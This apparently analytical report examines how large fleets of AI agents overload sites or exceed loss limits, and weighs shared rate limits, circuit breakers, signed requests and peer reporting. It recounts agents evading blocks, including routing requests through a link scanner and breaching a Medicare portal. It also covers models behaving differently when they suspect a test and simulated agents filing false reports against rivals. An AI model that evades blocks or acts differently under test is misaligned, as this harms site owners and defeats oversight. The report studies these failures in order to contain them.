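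Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse when Anthropic suppressed its internal signs of recognising an evaluation. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, that later model remarked more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. An assistant that suspects a test might reload the page less often. The effect is probably smaller here than in tests of misconduct, because an assistant that thinks reloading is harmless has no reason to hide it. The tester can make the copy more convincing by adding other visitors, and can check the result against the operator's records of what its agents sent to real sites. The test has failed if, for example, the fleet reloads every five minutes in the test but every minute in real use.

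The median depends on who the raters are, because observers' jobs affect how they read a log, and their countries' experience of cyberattacks may too. Pooling all the raters would produce a median that describes no actual group. It would be better to report a separate curve for each role and country, and to give most weight to the people who would have to respond. For the clinic, those are web contractors, but for a ministry's database they might be officials in a state that already distrusts the operator's government. The operator would want to know if such officials read the log as hostile after 50 requests while its own engineers are still unconcerned at 5,000.

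An operator could also use the test to make its agents look harmless without improving their behaviour. It could spread their requests over home connections, vary the timing and have every agent pose as an ordinary browser. The ratings would improve even though the page was just as slow. Anderson warns of a similar problem in training, where models are pushed to misbehave more subtly if an AI grader is added to punish bad behaviour that still earns a high reward. The ratings should therefore stay out of training, and the tester should publish them only alongside the harm measurements and a note of how the agents identified themselves.

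## How to restrain the total

Suppose a server can answer 50 requests a second and each of 1,000 agents keeps to a polite limit of one a second. Together they send 1,000 a second, twenty times what the server can handle, although no agent has exceeded its limit.

The operator could cut each agent's limit to one request every 20 seconds, which would protect the server when all 1,000 are active. But if only ten were active, they would leave 99% of the server's capacity idle. If the fleet grew to 5,000, the same limit would let through 250 requests a second. The right limit for one agent depends on how many others are active, and the agent usually lacks that information.

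### One allowance for the whole fleet

The usual remedy is a token bucket, a counter that all the agents share. Software adds 50 tokens to it every second, up to a maximum of, say, 100. Each request uses up one token, and an agent that finds the bucket empty has to wait. In any period of t seconds, the fleet can then send at most:

requests = 100 + 50t

A ten-second burst therefore contains no more than 600 requests, whether the fleet has ten agents or 10,000. When most agents are idle, the others can use the whole allowance.

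*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a shared limit of this kind for agents that use the same account with an AI provider. Providers already impose one. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic limits each customer organisation to between 50 and 4,000 requests a minute, depending on its tier, however many agents it runs. AI companies therefore treat a fleet of agents as a single customer to protect their own servers, and they could do the same to protect the websites that the agents visit.

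A shared allowance needs rules about which requests go first, because otherwise the busiest agents will take all the tokens. The *Guide* suggests putting requests from a waiting user ahead of background work, and explicitly rejecting new work when the queue is full. Rejected agents then have to wait longer before each new attempt, or they will flood the counter with requests instead of the website.

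Often the fleet doesn't need to make so many requests. The clinic's thousand assistants all load the same page, so their operator could load it once every five minutes and show the result to all of them, which would cut 12,000 loads an hour to 12. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI went further after its agents breached Australian websites, and now gives agents in the research environments involved stored copies of web pages. Stored copies can be out of date, which matters when patients are waiting for a cancelled appointment. The operator would also have to decide which patient to tell about the appointment, because otherwise all thousand assistants would try to book the same slot.

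### Counting damage as well as requests

Page requests are easy to count, but purchases and deletions differ in how much harm they can do and whether anyone can undo it. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. When a supplier's price jumped, every agent had good reason to buy immediately.

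Every order was within the individual limits, but the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times that limit on average. The same individual limits had been safe with ten agents, but with 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times what the company could tolerate.

Mohammadi instead proposes a running balance, kept by software that the agents can't alter. Before each order, the software estimates how much the company would lose after any refund or cancellation. The estimate is set high enough that the real loss should exceed it only one time in twenty, which comes to 52% of the price. A $15,000 order uses up $7,800 of the allowance, so the fleet can place 32 such orders. Each order goes ahead only if it fits within the allowances of the agent, its team and the whole company.

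The shared balance kept all 300 runs within the limit. It also made splitting transfers less useful, because it adds up money instead of counting orders. When colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, individual limits let all of it through, while the shared balance stopped it at $459,000.

With this protection, the fleet made only 14% of the purchases it tried to make during the price jump, and afterwards even routine orders had to wait for a new allowance. Letting someone approve a limited number of extra orders brought activity after the jump back to 93%, but the company had to knowingly accept $75,000 of additional risk. Doubling the allowance would also have let more orders through, but a third of the runs with the doubled allowance exceeded the company's limit.

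The method can fail without anyone noticing if the estimates are wrong. In one test, the company could recover only 25% of its money after a shared shock, down from 75%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the balance still looked safe. This is a serious weakness because a shared shock is what makes many agents act at once. Mohammadi also chose the prices and probabilities in the simulation, so the results show that a shared balance can work, but not how well a real company would estimate its losses.

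### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker lets the agents act freely until their total crosses a limit, then pauses them all. It doesn't require an estimate of how much harm each action will do, and it can catch problems that nobody foresaw. A breaker of this kind triggered the five-second pause that ended the steepest fall of the 2010 flash crash.

A circuit breaker's main weakness is that it acts only after the total is too high. If the breaker takes ten seconds to detect that the 1,000 agents are sending 1,000 requests a second, the server will have received 10,000 requests, compared with the 600 that a token bucket would have allowed. In Mohammadi's simulation, a breaker that detected losses instantly stopped the fleet at 1.03 times the company's limit. With a delay as long as the price jump, losses reached 2.2 times the limit. A late pause still lets an overloaded server recover, but it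 can't reverse orders the company has already placed.

Restarting is also difficult, because if all 1,000 agents resume together, they will overload the server again within a second. The operator has to bring them back in small groups. People may also rush to act before a pause begins. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, partly because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended it.

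In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend breakers at several levels. An organisation can limit how fast each of its agents acts and how much each consumes, while a marketplace can watch for many companies' agents moving together. In their example, shopping agents all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which raises its price, so they all switch again. A marketplace could slow these agents without stopping them, or require a delay between a decision and the transaction. Reid and colleagues admit that the thresholds are hard to set. A breaker with a low threshold would stop a thousand patients' assistants because of a harmless coincidence, and a rival could trip it deliberately.

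### Checking who the visitor is

Sites can enforce shared limits only if they can tell which requests come from the same fleet. An operator can show this by publishing a cryptographic key and having its agents sign each request with the matching secret key. The site checks each signature against the published key. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so someone who copies it can't use it elsewhere or much later.

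Names without such a check are easy to fake. The attackers who posed as a consumer AI agent to try out stolen passwords made all 414,210 of their visits in one week in October. A site that let in agents by name alone that week would have let in mostly attackers. Pogorelec reports that the attackers' visits were about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that the security company Cequence counted across five industries in the same week.

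The impostors in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (Markovic, 2026) were easier to expose. They used six crawler names belonging to four AI companies while searching websites for passwords and access keys. The security firm GreyNoise compared their 824 network addresses with the lists that AI companies publish, and none matched. The addresses were spread over 795 networks, so blocking whole networks would not have worked, but checking each address against the published lists would have caught every impostor.

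Checking an agent's name doesn't help when a harmless agent gives a false one. A telecom company noticed up to 32,000 requests a day from what looked like ordinary desktop browsers. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt a new version of the browser, but nearly all of this traffic switched within 48 hours, evidently because one operator was updating a whole fleet. The requests came from a personal AI agent that was reading bills and looking at phones for its users, so the company let it continue and kept watching.

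Cequence therefore advises sites to judge visitors by what they do, and to save extra checks for payments and account changes. The company sells bot protection, but the advice fits its evidence. The password thieves visited only the sign-in page and failed every time, while 85% of agent visits in a separate sample were for reading pages or comparing products.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that sites slow agents down by default instead of blocking them. An anonymous agent would get limited free access, as an anonymous person does, and an agent that proved whom it represented would get the access that person's subscription allows. Sites would block only agents that behaved maliciously. Agents would then have much less reason to disguise themselves, but a limit on each anonymous agent doesn't limit the combined traffic of a thousand of them, so a site would also need a shared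 limit for all anonymous agents.

A signature also doesn't show an agent's purpose, and an agent with a genuine signature can still misbehave. If OpenAI's research agents had signed their requests in June, one of them could still have broken into the Medicare portal, but the agency running the portal could have found out from its own logs whom to call.

### What agents could learn from internet scanners

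The University of Michigan researchers who scanned the whole internet in 2013 ended with advice for anyone who wanted to do the same. Most of it would suit a fleet of agents:

| Advice for scanners | Equivalent for a fleet |
|---|---|
| Warn your own network's staff, and check that the network can cope | Tell the staff who answer complaints what the agents are doing, and add up what they send to each site |
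| Explain the scan on a web page at the address it comes from | Publish what the agents do and how to reach a person |
| Let people opt out easily, and act on it promptly | Stop the whole fleet after one request, and not just one agent |
| Scan no more often than the research requires | Reload a page no more often than it is likely to change |
| Spread the traffic over time or over several addresses | Spread it over time, but don't disguise where it comes from |

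The last piece of advice needs the most adjustment. A scanner can reduce the load on any one network by spreading its probes over several addresses, all labelled with the researchers' names, but a fleet that spreads its requests over home internet connections looks like an attacker evading a block.

Advance notice helps only if it reaches someone who can use it. Sites can name a security contact in a security.txt file, and internet engineers have specified a way for a probe to include a link to a page explaining the probe. OpenAI's email to a generic government inbox shows how little a notice achieves without such a contact. OpenAI's review also identified agencies in New South Wales and Victoria, so the company needed several contacts in one country. It now says its monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for an urgent review.

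Scanners lost little coverage by identifying themselves and honoring opt-outs. Opt-outs removed about 0.1% of the internet's addresses from the Michigan scans, whereas about one site in five refuses visitors that identify themselves as AI. AI assistants that identified themselves and obeyed every refusal would be much less useful to customers than a rival company's assistants that did neither. Companies are therefore unlikely to adopt these rules for their agents unless sites treat honest visitors better than they do now.

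### Building restraint into the agent

Researchers tried for years to make an agent's own goals include a dislike of side effects. In 2020, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces an agent's reward R with:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/S) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the situation, a is an action and ∅ means doing nothing. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could then achieve some other goal i, such as reaching a particular place. The formula adds up how much the action changes these abilities, compared with doing nothing. S puts the result on a standard scale, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty applies when an ability grows as well as when it shrinks, so the agent loses reward for gathering power it doesn't need.

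In small grid-like test worlds, such agents avoided damage that nobody had told them to avoid, like pushing a box into a corner where they couldn't get it back out. Turner and others later got similar results in a larger simulated world with a single randomly generated extra goal. Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues then proposed rewarding an agent for what other agents could still do afterward, which comes closer to the clinic's problem.

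But a penalty on each agent's impact can fail to account for their combined impact. The clinic's server can handle ten page loads a second. One assistant that finds it idle and loads the page every five minutes adds about 0.03 milliseconds to the average wait. If 2,900 assistants each measured their impact this way, their estimates would add up to about a tenth of a second. The real delay would be 2.9 seconds, thirty times as long, because waiting times rise steeply as a server fills up. To measure their combined impact, the assistants would have to compare what happens with what would happen if all of them did nothing.

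An assistant could approximate this by choosing as if it were deciding for every copy at once. On the server that can answer 50 requests a second, 1,000 copies might each have a 3.6% chance of sending a request in any given second. They would average 36 requests a second and stay within the limit about 99% of the time. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, but this method leaves over a quarter of the capacity unused and works only if they know roughly how many copies there are. The software around the model should do the randomising, since some models ignore random numbers they are given.

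### What developers tell their models to do

For language models, developers have mostly replaced such formulas with written instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the company's models not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. It also notes that all copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. It suggests that a model imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best policy for all of them, which is close to choosing for all copies at once. But the exercise mainly concerns people who ask the same question with different motives, so a model would have to extend it to a thousand honest patients making the same request.

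The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic warns that "Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals."

The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), treated controlling side effects and staying within bounds as ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* replaced it on 29 October 2026 with a version organised around five values, including minimising harm. A model should now treat "the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if it thinks it is in a test. That rule would have been useful for the agents that mistook a real wiki for part of their test equipment.

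Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noticed two other changes that matter for a fleet. The first is that models should not get around a restriction by delegating to another agent or acting indirectly, as OpenAI's agents did when they sent requests through a link scanner. The second is that users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects. Mowshowitz regretted the second change, although he consulted an AI model whose assessment was that it made no practical difference. It might matter to a site owner, because the user who waives the instruction isn't the person who suffers the side effects. Other rules against causing harm would still apply.

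KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Written rules take little effort to write and reach every copy at once, but if a model misinterprets one, every copy may make the same mistake. Aviv Nahum of the security company Above Security told Smalley and Greig that nobody trying to contain something should rely on it to contain itself. An outside limit, such as a token bucket, works even when the model does not follow its instructions.

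### Stopping to ask

The most useful habit for an agent might be to stop when it is blocked. Much of the worst behaviour in 2026 began when a site or a sandbox blocked an agent and the agent looked for a way around. An agent that reported the block to its user would have left the Medicare portal alone.

Asking takes people's time, though. If 1,000 agents each ask about two refusals a day, and each question takes a person 30 seconds, answering them all takes nearly 17 hours a day. People facing that many questions will start approving requests without reading them. Users could answer for their own assistants in a minute a day, but each would see only two refusals and might reasonably say "try again later".

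The operator can do better by pooling refusals across agents. If the clinic turns away 20 assistants in ten minutes, the software can pause the other 980 and ask one member of staff a single question. Checking each agent separately can't reveal that the clinic wants no more contact from any of them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users can set rules for them, with a separate check before the agents act. That check would be a natural place to count refusals across the fleet.

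### Agents that police each other

On a platform with many operators, nobody may be able to supervise every agent, so the agents could report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) tested this in three simulated settings, where agents advertised products on social media, competed to give the best chatbot answers, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had written rules, and any agent could report another for breaking them.

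Half the agents were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by training a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, and others by telling a model to win at all costs or to misuse the reports. In the simplest system, one report removed an agent permanently. Bad agents, including ones whose training had never mentioned reporting, filed false reports to remove competitors. In the advertising and chatbot settings, the system removed good agents almost as fast as those trained to be bad.

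At the lake, these trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the right culprit. In the other two settings, a false report removes a competitor just as well as a true one.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. They scored each system on how well it removed rule-breakers without removing good agents, where 1 is no better than chance. They tested every system in 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent:

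| What happens after a report | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The reported agent is out | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small AI model checks the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| As above, and a false report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reports count for more if the reporter has been reliable | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| As above, and each false report costs more than the last | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The last system's best score was lower than that of three others, but it came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. That makes it the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent it faces. It gives a reporter with v confirmed reports and f false ones a reliability of:

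reliability = (2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. If k is 3 and the agent files ten true reports and ten false ones, its reliability falls to about 0.07, so the platform all but ignores it. If the penalty didn't rise and true and false reports counted equally, its reliability would be 0.52, and the agent could keep using true reports to make its lies credible.

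In these tests, a false report describes harmless actions as hostile in order to hurt whoever took them. A company's agents could do the same outside a simulation by reporting a rival's harmless fleet as an attack. The rising penalty would make this harder to repeat, although an honest agent that often misread harmless patterns would lose its influence too.

Peer reports suit rules that one agent can break. The clinic's assistants all follow their rules, so none of them has anything to report. A platform would first need a rule about the total, and then a way to decide which agents should give way. The simulations also lasted only 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt didn't test whether a clever opponent could learn to fool the model that checks the reports.

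### Hotlines and notices between states

For decades, governments have used notice and agreed procedures to keep their actions from being read as hostile. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive, and the next year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*. Washington used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, which Soviet officers watching the aircraft would otherwise have had to guess.

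In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep a safe distance and not simulate attacks on each other. Officers from both navies also met every year to go through complaints. Serious incidents became rarer, though relations were improving at the time, which may account for some of the decline. The agreement didn't settle real disputes. In 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed.

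A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after telling Russia about it in advance, but the message was never passed on to the radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell harmlessly into the sea. Sometimes the other side refuses to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

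These cases suggest that a channel helps when both sides want to avoid a fight and the message reaches the people monitoring the activity. For AI agents, those people include the staff who read a ministry's server logs as well as the diplomats. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended an existing crisis channel to cover cyber incidents, and Washington used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Most of the stolen emails had been published by then, so it is hard to tell whether the warning had any effect.

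A government also can't explain agents it knows nothing about. If an American company's research agents start probing a Chinese ministry, officials in Washington need to hear from the company before they can reassure anyone. An agreement between states would therefore work better if companies had to report such incidents quickly to their own governments. The yearly naval meetings may be the easiest part to copy, since they let people who understand the details compare records without waiting for a crisis.

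### Who sets the limit when operators compete

One company can give all its own agents a single allowance, but not its rivals' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations have agreed on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet, where no central party has the standing to set rules for everyone. Most websites are in the third situation.

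The site's owner seems best placed to choose the total, because the owner knows what the server can take and deals with the consequences when it fails. Dividing the total is harder. Suppose a site accepts 50 requests a second from ten operators, one with 910 users and nine with ten users each. With equal shares, a customer of the large operator gets one request every three minutes, while a customer of a small one gets one every two seconds. The large operator could also gain a larger share by splitting itself into 91 companies. If shares were based on the number of users, every customer would get one request every 20 seconds, but every operator would have a reason to exaggerate its user count. If the site sold its capacity, operators would have less reason to lie, but patients who couldn't pay would get fewer chances at an appointment.

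Owners can also abuse the power to set limits. A shop with its own AI assistant might set the limit for rival assistants to zero and claim that this prevents overload. An industry body could set fairer shares, but a competition authority will question an agreement between competitors on how much each may do. For services that people depend on, such as clinics and benefit offices, a regulator could require equal treatment without setting the limits itself.

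Voluntary restraint is hardest to keep up when operators compete for something scarce, because a company whose assistants hold back loses appointments to faster rivals. A limit that the clinic enforces on every operator removes this disadvantage, since the clinic doesn't answer requests above the limit. A waiting list would be better still, because the clinic would offer each cancelled slot to the next patient in line and no assistant would have a reason to reload the page.
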